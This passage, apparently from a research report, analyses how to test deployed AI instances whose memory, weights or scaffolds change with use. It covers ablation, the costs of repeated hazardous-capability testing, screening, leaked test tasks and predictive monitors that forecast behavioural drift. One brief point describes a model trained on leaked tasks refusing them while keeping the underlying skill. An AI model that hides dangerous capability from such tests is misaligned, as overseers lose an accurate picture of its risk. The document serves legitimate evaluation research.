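The averages also hid opposite effects. When existing memory systems chose the notes, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code received identical text for each task. The text changed both models' results in 118 cases, and in 64 of those one model improved while the other got worse. In 61 of the 64, the model that improved had done worse without the notes. Extra text can't improve the results of a model that already solves a task every time, but it can make them worse.

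Notes from a larger model can lower a smaller model's scores. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model notes drawn from the work of a related 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's score on a programming test fell from 42.7% without memory to 34.1% with these notes. On a mathematics test, its score fell from 52.2% without memory to 50.6% with the larger model's notes, but rose to 60.0% with notes from its own work. Chang and colleagues suggest that notes mix knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that produced them.

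*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) had better results. Stronger and weaker models benefited from each other's memories, but models still did best with their own. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) gave several models the same package of saved skills. On one benchmark, the largest open-weight models gained most and the smallest gained nothing. On another, the smallest gained 13.4 points and three larger ones showed no measurable gain.

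A failed transplant therefore doesn't rule out memory as the cause of a gain, since the new model may be unable to use notes that suit the old one. A successful transplant is stronger evidence that memory caused the gain, if irrelevant notes of the same length don't produce the same improvement. Given the mixed results, a developer also can't predict an instance's performance after a model upgrade by adding its old memory gain to the new model's score.

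### When the learning is in the weights

Ablation is harder for weights than for notes, because nobody can reliably remove a single lesson from a network. A higher score alone also doesn't show which of the two changed, because both can produce similar gains. In the EvoPathBench study, Lin and colleagues gave a model a skill file that a larger model had developed, and separately trained the smaller model's weights on records of the larger model's work. The skill file raised the smaller model's score by 1.96 points, and the training raised it by 2.19.

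Ablation can mislead when a lesson is stored in both an instance's notes and its weights. Suppose the instance scores 50 with the lesson in either place or both, and 20 without it. If the lesson is in both, deleting the notes doesn't lower the score, and neither does restoring the old weights. Removing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters, although removing both would lower the score to 20. The Shapley values would be 15 each, which doesn't show this redundancy either.

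If testers have a saved earlier version of the weights, they can restore it, leave the notes and scaffold unchanged, and measure the difference in performance. This lets them treat the weight changes learned in use as a fourth component, separate from the developer's updates. It is easiest when those changes are stored in an adapter that the software can unload. But an adapter trained for the old base model may not work with the new one, in which case some combinations of adapter and base model can't be scored meaningfully. The developer could train a new adapter on the same records, but it might not learn the same things.

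Comparing two saved versions shows how much changed between two dates, but not which experience caused the change. More frequent saves narrow the search. If a skill appeared in one jump and stayed, testers with 26 weekly versions could find the week of the jump with about five tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the jump, and so on. To find the experience responsible, they would have to retrain from the version before the jump with some records left out.

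### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI systems gain from experience on six kinds of work: adapting to a codebase, monitoring radio channels, analysing disease studies, exploring a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. Each task is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern, and learning that pattern helps with later problems. A series of existing test questions would not be suitable because, as Asawa (2026) notes in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, solving one competition maths problem need not help with the next.

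In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure names and in inconsistent formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

The researchers run each system twice, once keeping its experience and once resetting it before every problem. The gain on problem $t$ is the difference in reward:

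$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}.$$

To compare tasks, they divide the average gain by the largest possible gain, which is the maximum score minus the system's average score without experience. In the invented example, keeping the new memory raises the score from 32 to 62 out of 100, a normalised gain of $30/68 = 44\%$. The measure isolates the effect of memory for one base model and one scaffold, and doesn't show how the same memory method would perform with others.

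Plain in-context learning, which simply keeps the whole history in the prompt, did better overall than systems designed to manage memory. These are the normalised gains for three of the models:

| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | |

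ACE, which updates a "playbook" after each problem, cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for plain in-context learning with the same model. Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, matched plain in-context learning on gain but earned less reward. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better, although the margins of error overlap. The effect of a memory method seems to depend on the model.

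Having the right information in memory was not always enough. In the disease task, one system with a notepad dismissed relevant findings because it wrongly attributed them to a different study.

Plain in-context learning may not keep succeeding over months of use. The tasks ran to tens of problems, which Asawa says may have been too few to expose the method's limits. The researchers did not test systems that update their weights, and newer models have since replaced those in the table. The average also combines very different results across tasks. Sonnet 4.6, given its whole history, learned a good deal about sales and radio channels but very little about the codebase, the task closest to a coding agent's work.

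### How much the model and the scaffold explain

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average across four types of task, the model explained 58% of the variance in scores (a measure of how widely they spread), the scaffold 12%, and the interaction between model and scaffold another 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs. For finding facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and the interaction together explained 40%.

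*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports much smaller shares for three models in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks first, which removes the differences between easy and hard tasks, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* analysed each success or failure separately. Its agents also solved 84% to 98% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help. In both studies, the model explained several times as much of the variance as the scaffold.

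These shares also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Comparing five nearly identical models would make scaffolds look important. When Wang and colleagues considered only three of their five models, the scaffold mattered more than the model for patient histories. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) pooled results from several benchmarks but could only weakly estimate the effect of scaffolds, because most scaffolds appeared in just one benchmark.

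A scaffold update can matter even if scaffolds account for only a small share of gains on average. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Scaffolds can also determine whether an agent finishes. On two of the medical task types, the share of runs that produced an answer differed between scaffolds by as much as 54 percentage points, but on questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A low score on a hazardous test may therefore mean that the agent ran out of time. A scaffold update that fixes this could raise the score sharply without adding knowledge.

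The same scaffold component can help one model and hurt another. Ming Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that required combining facts, adding self-reflection to tools lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.369 to 0.441. The larger model's result is tentative because it comes from a single run. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a component will have no effect on a new model because it had none on the old one.

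But interactions are not always large. For the smaller model, adding up the separate effects of the five components explained 92% of the variation between combinations. Tools had by far the largest Shapley value, and planning had a negative one. In a case like this, testing components one at a time would show their effects fairly accurately.

### Recalled answers and transferable skill

Even when memory clearly caused a gain, the instance may not have learned a general skill. Its notes might contain an exploit that works on only one server. Repeating the same test tasks can't distinguish such an exploit from a skill that would work against other targets.

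*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports a test of a memory system by employees of the company that makes it. They used 97 banking tasks, with four attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate was 39.7% with memory and 24.8% without it. Rules saved by one model also helped another. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from Sonnet 5's rules, and Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 from Mistral Large's. But much of the gain could be recall, because the tests used the same tasks that had produced the rules, and the rules preserved important values word for word.

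Testing on new tasks separates the two. Lin and colleagues tested their trading agents on unseen tasks similar to the ones they had learned from, and on others with a changed presentation or different opponents. The SkillOpt agent scored 0.76 points above an agent that learned nothing on the similar tasks, but 0.27 points below it on the changed ones. SkillBoost's advantage over that agent fell by about two-thirds, from 1.60 to 0.54 points.

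Changing the purpose of a task can also reduce the benefit. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills for handling PDF files lost 4.8 to 7.5 points when they were transferred to a different professional role, since one role summarises documents and another extracts data from them. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that memory transferred more reliably to a new model than to a new dataset.

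A hazardous capability test that uses only new targets could miss exploits the system remembers from earlier work. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) compared tasks whose answers a particular memory contained with similar tasks whose answers it did not. The memory helped in 36.0% of the first group and 6.8% of the second. Testers should therefore include tasks close to the instance's past work, as well as new tasks of equal difficulty.

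Suppose the instance scores 62 on familiar attack tasks with its new notes and 32 without them. On new tasks, it scores 38 with the notes and 32 without. The equal scores without notes suggest that the two sets are equally hard, so about 6 points of the 30-point gain on familiar tasks reflect transferable skill and 24 depend on details of familiar targets.

The remedy also depends on what the notes contain. If they hold an exploit for one company's server, the developer can warn the company, which can fix the flaw even if the user has kept a copy of the exploit. A general method for finding such flaws threatens companies that nobody can identify in advance, and deleting names and passwords from the notes would not remove it.

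## What repeated testing costs

The cost of running a round of tests is the product of five numbers: how many instances testers examine ($I$), how many domains of danger they cover ($D$), how many tasks each domain has ($K$), how many times they run each task ($R$) and the price of a run ($p$). Saving and isolating each instance adds an amount $a$, and experts spend $H$ hours on grading and review at an hourly rate $w$. The total is

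$$C = I\,(D K R\,p + a) + H w.$$

In an invented example, 300 instances are each tested on 50 tasks in each of 5 domains, with 3 runs of each task at $5 a run. Each instance needs 750 runs, which cost $3,750. All 300 need 225,000 runs, which cost $1.125 million a round, or $4.5 million a year with quarterly tests. If saving and isolating an instance costs $100, and experts at $150 an hour spend half an hour on each of 2% of the transcripts, the experts would work 2,250 hours and the total would rise to about $1.5 million a round. Lowering the bound on dangerous instances tenfold would take ten times the sample, and so ten times the money.

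Finding the cause of a gain adds further cost. If testers ran all eight combinations of old and new base model, memory and scaffold on every instance, the runs alone would cost $9 million a round. It would be better to run them only on instances that the test flags, and only in the domain concerned. At 150 runs per combination, this would cost $6,000 for one instance in one domain, but it would reveal only large effects. Detecting the smallest interaction in the previous section's example required about 4,200 runs per combination, which would cost $168,000 for a single instance.

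### Published prices

The price of an agent task varies several hundredfold, though five dollars is a reasonable guess. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for three frontier models run on several benchmarks in the same scaffold. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, gives prices from November. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports what the institute paid for hacking tests, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) surveys costs across the field.

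| Type of task | Tasks | Cost of attempting each task once | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites (*WebArena-Pro*) | 300 | $166–800 | $0.55–2.67 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 500 | $715–935 | $1.43–1.87 |
| Research with web and files (GAIA) | 165 | $122–1,305 | $0.74–7.91 |
| Hacking, with up to 50 million tokens (AISI) | – | – | about $10 |
| Replicating research papers (PaperBench) | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 |

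A multiple-choice biology question needs only one reply, so it costs far less than any of these. A developer that tests its own model also pays only the cost of computing, not the public price. Spending more does not reliably bring out more capability. On one web benchmark in the survey, one agent solved 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while another solved 42% for $171.

Hacking tests are expensive because recent models keep making progress after tens of millions of tokens. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the same 50-million limit. The researchers ran each task five times. With five runs at $10 each, the hacking domain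 in the example would cost $750,000 a round instead of $225,000. If every domain cost that much, quarterly tests would cost $15 million a year.

Extra computing is not always worth the money. For software repair, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled an already generous computing limit and gained 0.3 percentage points. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI, proposes measuring the cost per success at several limits to find where it is lowest. This measurement shows what an attacker on a budget would do, but a well-funded attacker could keep paying past that point.

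Repeated runs are another large expense. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. The survey estimates that running everything eight times to get more reliable results would have cost about $320,000.

The yearly cost of retesting may not fall, even though this year's test should be cheaper to repeat next year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly. But testers also need to keep up with what new models can do. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each equal gain in performance was more expensive than the last. Tests are also getting harder to build. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that future hacking tests will probably need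 defenders who detect and counter the attack, which makes the tests "significantly more complex and expensive".

### Tests that need people

Software can grade tasks with results it can check, such as whether an exploit retrieved a hidden file or whether a multiple-choice answer matches the key. Language models can grade some of the other tasks cheaply. In most of the *WebArena-Pro* runs, judging 300 tasks cost less than $4. Experts are harder to replace when the answer is a plan for producing a dangerous virus, because nobody can safely check the plan by following it. Experts also have to write the tasks and investigate surprising results.

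The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, gives durations rather than prices. Comparing a model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether the model removes a particular obstacle to severe harm takes a few days to a couple of weeks, because experts do part of the work. At two weeks per instance, one team would need more than eleven years to test 300 instances, and testing them all in one quarter would take about 46 teams.

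Human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, are not feasible for individual instances. The laboratory trial mentioned in the first section, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave novices 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. The group with AI had 77 people, so repeating the trial for 300 instances would require about 23,000 people in the AI groups, even if all the instances shared one control group. The results would still be imprecise. In the original trial, 4 of the 77 participants with AI completed the core work, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, after companies had released newer models.

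Studies of computer-based tasks are easier to run. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 novices and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but models working alone often did better than both. For computer-based tasks, an automated test may therefore be a fair substitute for a human study, and will often err on the side of caution. It is a poor substitute for a human study of laboratory work, where Hong and colleagues found a gap between models' benchmark scores and how much the models help people.

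The Frontier Model Forum suggests running uplift studies periodically and applying the results to representative models. A developer could likewise run one study on a typical instance, then use automated tests to look for instances that have diverged from it.

### Screening before the full test

Two-stage testing saves the most money. Suppose testers give all 300 instances a $50 screen and only the 30 highest scorers the full $3,750 test. The screens cost $15,000 and the full tests $112,500, so the round costs $127,500, compared with $1.125 million for giving all 300 the full test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may do something similar with new models, running part of a benchmark first and the rest if the results come close to a level of concern.

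The scheme catches a dangerous instance only if both stages do. If the screen picks out a share $s_1$ of dangerous instances, and the full test flags a share $s_2$ of those, the overall sensitivity is

$$s = s_1 s_2 \le s_1.$$

Suppose a screen selects 30 of 300 instances for the full test. If the screen has a 60% chance of selecting a dangerous instance and the full test has an 80% chance of detecting it once selected, the overall chance of detection is 48%. Testing the 30 more thoroughly cannot find a dangerous instance among the 270 that were not selected.

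A screen should differ from the full test in more than size. Fifty dollars buys ten runs, or two in each domain. If a dangerous instance completes a hazardous task once in ten attempts, two attempts would reveal this only 19% of the time. Easier steps from the same attack, with partial credit for progress, would probably give more information per run. A screen that stopped at 10 million tokens would also have missed the late solutions in AISI's tests, although an instance with a working exploit in its notes might finish well before the limit. Testers could measure a screen's sensitivity on instances they have cultivated themselves, since they know what those have learned.

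Testers could spend the savings on a larger sample. Two-stage testing costs $425 per instance if a tenth of instances go on to the full test, so $1.125 million would cover about 2,600 instances instead of 300. If no instance failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous instances would be about 0.24%, compared with 1.25% from full tests on 300. Two-stage testing therefore gives stronger assurance even though it misses more than half of the dangerous instances it examines, but only if the misses are random.

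### Choosing tasks and stopping early

Tasks that every agent solves, or that none does, do not help tell agents apart. In a standard model of test questions, if a share $q$ of agents solve a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is greatest when half of them solve it. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, therefore kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, and barely changed the agents' ranking.

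One software benchmark was cut from 50 tasks to 21. The same cut in every domain would reduce the cost of the full test in the example from $3,750 to $1,575. According to the survey, ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks can be cut a hundredfold or more and still rank models well, but agent benchmarks can be cut only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

The smaller set ranks agents well but predicts their absolute scores much less reliably. Ndzomga calls the method inappropriate for claims about absolute capability, and testing for hazardous capabilities requires such claims. The method also discards the hardest tasks, which a newly dangerous instance might be the first to solve. It suits the screen better, because the screen only has to rank instances. Even there, it may work less well than in Ndzomga's data, which covered many models and scaffolds, because instances of one model may be much more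 alike.

Testers can also stop once the verdict is certain. Suppose they run each of 50 tasks once, in random order, and regard an instance as dangerous if it solves at least 25. After 26 failures, it can no longer reach 25. An instance that solves one task in ten will reach 26 failures after about 29 tasks on average, so stopping then saves 42% of the runs without changing any verdict. But the testers don't get a full score, so they can't precisely estimate the safety margin that determines when the next test is due.

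Shi and colleagues shorten individual runs instead. They trained two classifiers on past runs by other agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure, and ended a run when either classifier's confidence was high enough. This reduced the number of steps by 26% on SWE-bench Verified, where 95% of predictions were correct, and by 13% to 25% on two other benchmarks.

In tests for hazardous capabilities, wrongly predicting failure is the most serious error. The classifiers learned how other agents usually fail, so they might cut off an instance that has learned an unusual method, or an attack that succeeds only after hours of failed attempts. Because each classifier has its own threshold, testers could require much more confidence to stop a run for predicted failure than for predicted success. They would also need many past runs. Shi and colleagues used more than 21,000, and no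 comparable collection seems to exist for adapted instances.

### Grouping instances and reusing results

If the 300 agents read 60 shared memory stores, testing one agent per store would cost $225,000 instead of $1.125 million. These tests would miss little if the agents sharing each store also have the same tools and permissions. Grouping agents with separate memories because the text in those memories looks similar is riskier, since a single document may make one of two otherwise identical agents dangerous.

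A developer can share some test runs across instances by measuring each gain against an empty memory instead of the instance's own earlier one. It can then run the four combinations without memory once for all instances with the same tools and instructions, which cuts the cost of testing all eight combinations from $9 million to about $4.5 million. However, the results then show what memory has added since release rather than since the last test.

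Organisations could also share results. According to the survey, AI companies, academics, auditors and journalists all pay for much the same runs because hardly anyone publishes detailed outputs in a form that others can use. The European Commission's chapter also encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. But shared results retain the weaknesses of the elicitation methods used at the time, and publishing full transcripts of hazardous tests would reveal the tasks and possibly the answers.

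### Tasks that leak

Each time testers reuse a task, it has another chance to leak. In the example, testers would run each of the 250 tasks 3,600 times a year. One misfiled transcript could put a task into the training data for the next model, or into a memory store that many agents read. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues also came across questions from two benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for one of the benchmarks early. RAND observed a model using progress that a different model had left in the test environment, so testers should rebuild their practice servers after every run.

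A leaked task usually raises the score and causes a false alarm. It is worse when a leak makes the model look safer on the next test than it is, which can occur if a developer's safety training happens to include leaked tasks. The model may learn to refuse those particular tasks while keeping the skill behind them.

Testers can protect themselves by holding some tasks back and comparing scores on used and unused tasks. The survey cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks, 7 of which held none back. New tasks can cost more than the test runs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive expects to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty flaws would cost $2.5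 million to $5 million, about as much as a year of test runs in the example.

### Money, experts and time

A rough calculation supports Pacchiardi and colleagues' view that nobody can test every instance after every change. Suppose a product has a million instances that each bring in $20 a month, or $240 million a year in total. One full test of every instance would cost $3.75 billion, and running the $50 screen on every instance each quarter would cost $200 million a year. If the developer spent 1% of its revenue on tests, it would have 60 cents per instance each quarter, roughly the price of one website task with the cheapest agent in *WebArena-Pro*.

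However, a developer can learn a good deal from a sample, and quarterly tests of 300 instances would cost less than 2% of the same revenue. The survey calls evaluation "a rounding error" compared with the $50 million to $100 million it costs to train a frontier model. Cost is therefore a good reason not to test every instance. It is a weak reason for a large developer to test none, though a stronger one for a university or a small company.

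Experts are harder to get than computing power. A developer would need 14 full-time specialists to finish the 2,250 hours of review in the example within a month. Some work on biological or nuclear weapons may also require people with security clearance and facilities where they can handle the material, and a developer cannot arrange either at short notice. Developers also compete with governments for these experts. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter called for 100 staff in the EU AI Office's safety unit and warned that the market for such talent is extremely tight. Two-stage testing may help more with this shortage than with money. If a developer ran a tenth as many full tests and experts still read 2% of the transcripts, review would take 225 hours.

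Testers also get little time with the models. Axios reported in July 2026 that some had only days to study a new model, rather than the weeks they used to have, and that researchers often share one connection with a usage cap. That cap can matter more than the length of the tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests agents on simulated networks, stops each task after two hours. At that limit, the 45,000 hacking runs in the example would take at most 90,000 hours, or less than four days with 1,000 runs at a time. A tester allowed only 20 runs at a time could need more than six months.

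## Forecasting how instances will change instead of testing each one

A developer that can test only a few hundred instances at a time could try to predict how the rest will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this instead of testing every instance after every change. They want evaluators to study trajectories, the paths that a system's behaviour takes as it learns. Their position paper includes no experiment and no working version of the method.

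The proposal has two aims. The first, "landscape characterisation", is to map the behaviours a system can reach and how likely it is to reach them. This includes, for example, finding out how often ordinary use produces a dangerous instance and whether capabilities can grow without limit. The second, "trajectory forecasting", is to predict how a particular instance will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues think landscape characterisation matters more for accidental drift, and trajectory forecasting more for hostile users, whose inputs may show that they are pushing an instance towards dangerous behaviour.

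Both aims require a compact description of behaviour. Psychologists describe people by their traits rather than by everything that has happened to them, and Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise describe an instance by a "behavioural profile" of its capabilities and propensities. The profile leaves out particular facts, tools and permissions, so a stored password could make an instance dangerous without changing its profile.

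### Simulated histories

Testers would draw the map by building a sandbox in which many copies of a system go through long simulated histories of use. They could script the inputs, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own tasks. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. At regular intervals, the testers would pause learning, test each copy and then let it continue.

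The trading study by Lin and colleagues comes closest to such a sandbox because it tested frozen copies of agents as they learned. Its main experiments used 1.8 billion tokens and cost about CNY 36,280 (roughly $5,000) at list prices. But each path had only five learning tasks, with three trading decisions per task, and the researchers did not try to forecast anything. Simulating six months of a coding agent's work would take far more computing.

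Some of the paths changed direction. In one experiment, the researchers reversed a market pattern after three tasks and measured how agents adapted. SkillBoost's score relative to an agent that learned nothing rose from −0.28 to 0.38 after one task with the new pattern, then fell to 0.00 after another. SkillOpt's score fell from 0.03 to −0.56, then rose to 0.44. Extending the first change in a straight line would have predicted the wrong direction in both cases. Some of this may be noise, because none of the adaptation effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

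### One record and one forecast

Each sandbox history supplies records of the instance's state, what happened to it next, and the result of a later test. In an invented example, a coding agent has 140 notes, 12 saved skills and a score of 31 on attack tasks after two months. Over the next month it works on 60 debugging tasks and 20 reports of security flaws, and at month three it scores 38.

If testers measure each copy at the start and after each of six months, every pair of the seven dates gives a record. That makes 21 records per history, or 21,000 from 1,000 histories. These overlap heavily and contain much less information than 21,000 separate histories would. At the earlier illustrative price of $750 for a test in one domain, the 6,000 monthly tests would cost $4.5 million, as much as a year of quarterly tests on 300 instances in all five domains. Running the simulated histories would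 cost extra.

A predictive monitor is a model that learns from these records to forecast the later test result. The sandbox records include what happened to the instance next, but nobody knows what a real user will do. Suppose that a score above 50 is dangerous. For one deployed agent, the monitor estimates a 10% chance of crossing that threshold within three months if its user continues with ordinary debugging, and 60% if the user takes up security work. If the developer thinks the user has a 40% chance of switching, the forecast is

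$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.30.$$

Long forecasts are harder still because the agent's own answers influence what its user asks next.

Testers can check the monitor on histories they kept out of its training. If the monitor is calibrated, about 30% of the instances it gives a 30% chance of crossing the threshold will cross it. The illustrative results below cover 300 held-out histories.

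| Forecast chance of crossing | Histories | Expected to cross | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 7 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 21 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the last row, so the monitor underestimates the risk of the most dangerous group. Testers could treat its 30% forecasts as about 50%. But even a calibrated monitor can be useless for choosing which instances to test. About 11% of all these histories crossed the threshold, so a monitor that gave every instance an 11% chance would be calibrated but wouldn't show which ones were riskier.

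Very rare dangers are a bigger problem. If ordinary use makes 10 instances in a million dangerous, a sample of 1,000 realistic histories has only a 1% chance of including at least one. The monitor would have no examples to learn from, and testers couldn't check its forecasts of such events. Testers could add copies they had deliberately made dangerous, but these might develop differently from instances that become dangerous through ordinary use.

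### How predictable behaviour has been

The best evidence for forecasting concerns learning within a single conversation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new yes-or-no question in the same way. They also "steered" the model by adding a signal to its internal activity. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their formula is

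$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $b$ reflects the model's initial reluctance. The researchers fit $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the data. $p$ follows an S-curve as examples accumulate. With invented values of $b=-4$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$ and no steering, $p$ is 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 64 and 73% after 100. Testers who stopped at 16 examples might think the model was resistant.

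The formula's predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and the correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which $p$ passes 50%. But the held-out data came from other steering strengths, not from later in the same conversations, so the study doesn't show that 16 examples are enough to predict behaviour after 100. All the examples also pushed the model in one direction, whereas real use is mixed. Bigelow and colleagues fit the formula to average behaviour, worked mainly with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured a propensity rather than a capability. In some other models, steering had no clear effect.

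*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes models trained to read one chain of reasoning from a target model and predict, for example, whether the target would give the same answer if run again. They did better than strong models that read the reasoning without this training. Their success depended partly on starting from a copy of the target, so a good monitor may have to be built from the model it monitors. However, the target did not learn between runs.

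Predicting the effects of stored lessons has been harder. Lin and colleagues tested proposed changes to an agent's skill file on practice cases, then on unseen tasks. The two sets of results agreed only 56% to 57% of the time. A monitor would have to predict the combined effect of many such changes.

### Small differences that grow

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could defeat the whole approach. One is that a monitor relies on similar instances with similar experiences turning out alike. In a chaotic system they don't, because a tiny initial difference $\delta_0$ grows exponentially:

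$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value means that differences grow. If $\Delta$ is the largest error a forecast can tolerate, the forecast is useful for a time of about

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Suppose differences double every week, and testers can measure an instance's state to within 0.1 points and tolerate an error of 10 points. The forecast then remains useful for 6.6 weeks. Measuring the state ten times more precisely would add only 3.3 weeks.

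Some evidence suggests that small differences grow this way in AI systems, although it comes from debates and reasoning rather than months of learning. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five AI agents that debated policy for 20 rounds. With all randomness removed, exact reruns were identical, but rewording or reformatting the scenario without changing its meaning often changed the committee's decision. In separate tests on commercial models, identical runs of one scenario also drifted apart. The gap doubled about every 31 rounds when all the agents used the same model, and about every 7 when they used different ones. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved mathematical chaos.

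Two of those researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, later found that many small differences have little effect. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), they slightly changed a model's internal state at selected words. The text changed within ten tokens in 11.8% of trials where the model's two most likely next words were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one word was clearly ahead. They followed 15 of the altered texts to the end of the debate, and only 3 led to a different final decision. Because they had selected these 15, the result doesn't show how often altered texts change the decision in general.

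Differences between instances may also grow unevenly. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) found signs of chaos in language models' step-by-step reasoning, with similar runs separating in sudden jumps. If learning instances separated in the same way, a forecast could be accurate for weeks and then fail with little warning.

One pair of nearly identical instances that diverge exponentially would prove that a system is sensitive in that region, but even a million pairs that stay close would not rule out sensitivity, because the next pair might start somewhere untested. Testers would also have to rule out chance as the cause of a divergence. Lin and colleagues ran one saved set of skills 50 times on the same trading task, and it beat the agent without skills in 43 runs but did worse in the other 7. Testers therefore need to control the randomness or compare averages over many runs.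 Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that randomness doesn't remove the problem, since noisy systems can amplify small differences too.

### Several stable outcomes

The other obstacle is that learning may settle into one of several stable patterns, which mathematicians call attractors. Suppose one assistant happens to save a note that its user likes detailed security advice. It retrieves the note, gives more of that advice and saves more notes like the first. An otherwise identical assistant that never saved the first note might settle into caution. If every simulated history started like the second assistant's, testers would never see the first outcome in the sandbox.

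Even a varied sandbox can miss an outcome. If one history in 10,000 leads to a dangerous pattern, 1,000 simulated histories have a 90% chance of missing it, although about 100 of a million real instances would develop it. Testers need only one history that reaches a pattern to show that it exists, but they can't show that they have found every pattern, however many histories they simulate, because another might be rarer or might require inputs that the simulated users never give.

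Evidence from conversations is partly reassuring. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The conversations began alike but settled into a different characteristic style for each model. Selected debates ended similarly when repeated with three random seeds. If learning settled this consistently, sandbox tests could reveal the main outcome fairly easily.

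But the outcome also depended on the partner. When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku drew others toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. So simulated users would have to resemble the people and agents an instance deals with. Ko and Geiping also cite research in which DeepSeek-V3's outcomes fell into several distinct clusters, which could be predicted from the starting conversation. Multiple outcomes are less of a problem if an instance's early history shows which one it is heading for.

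### Designs that keep learning predictable

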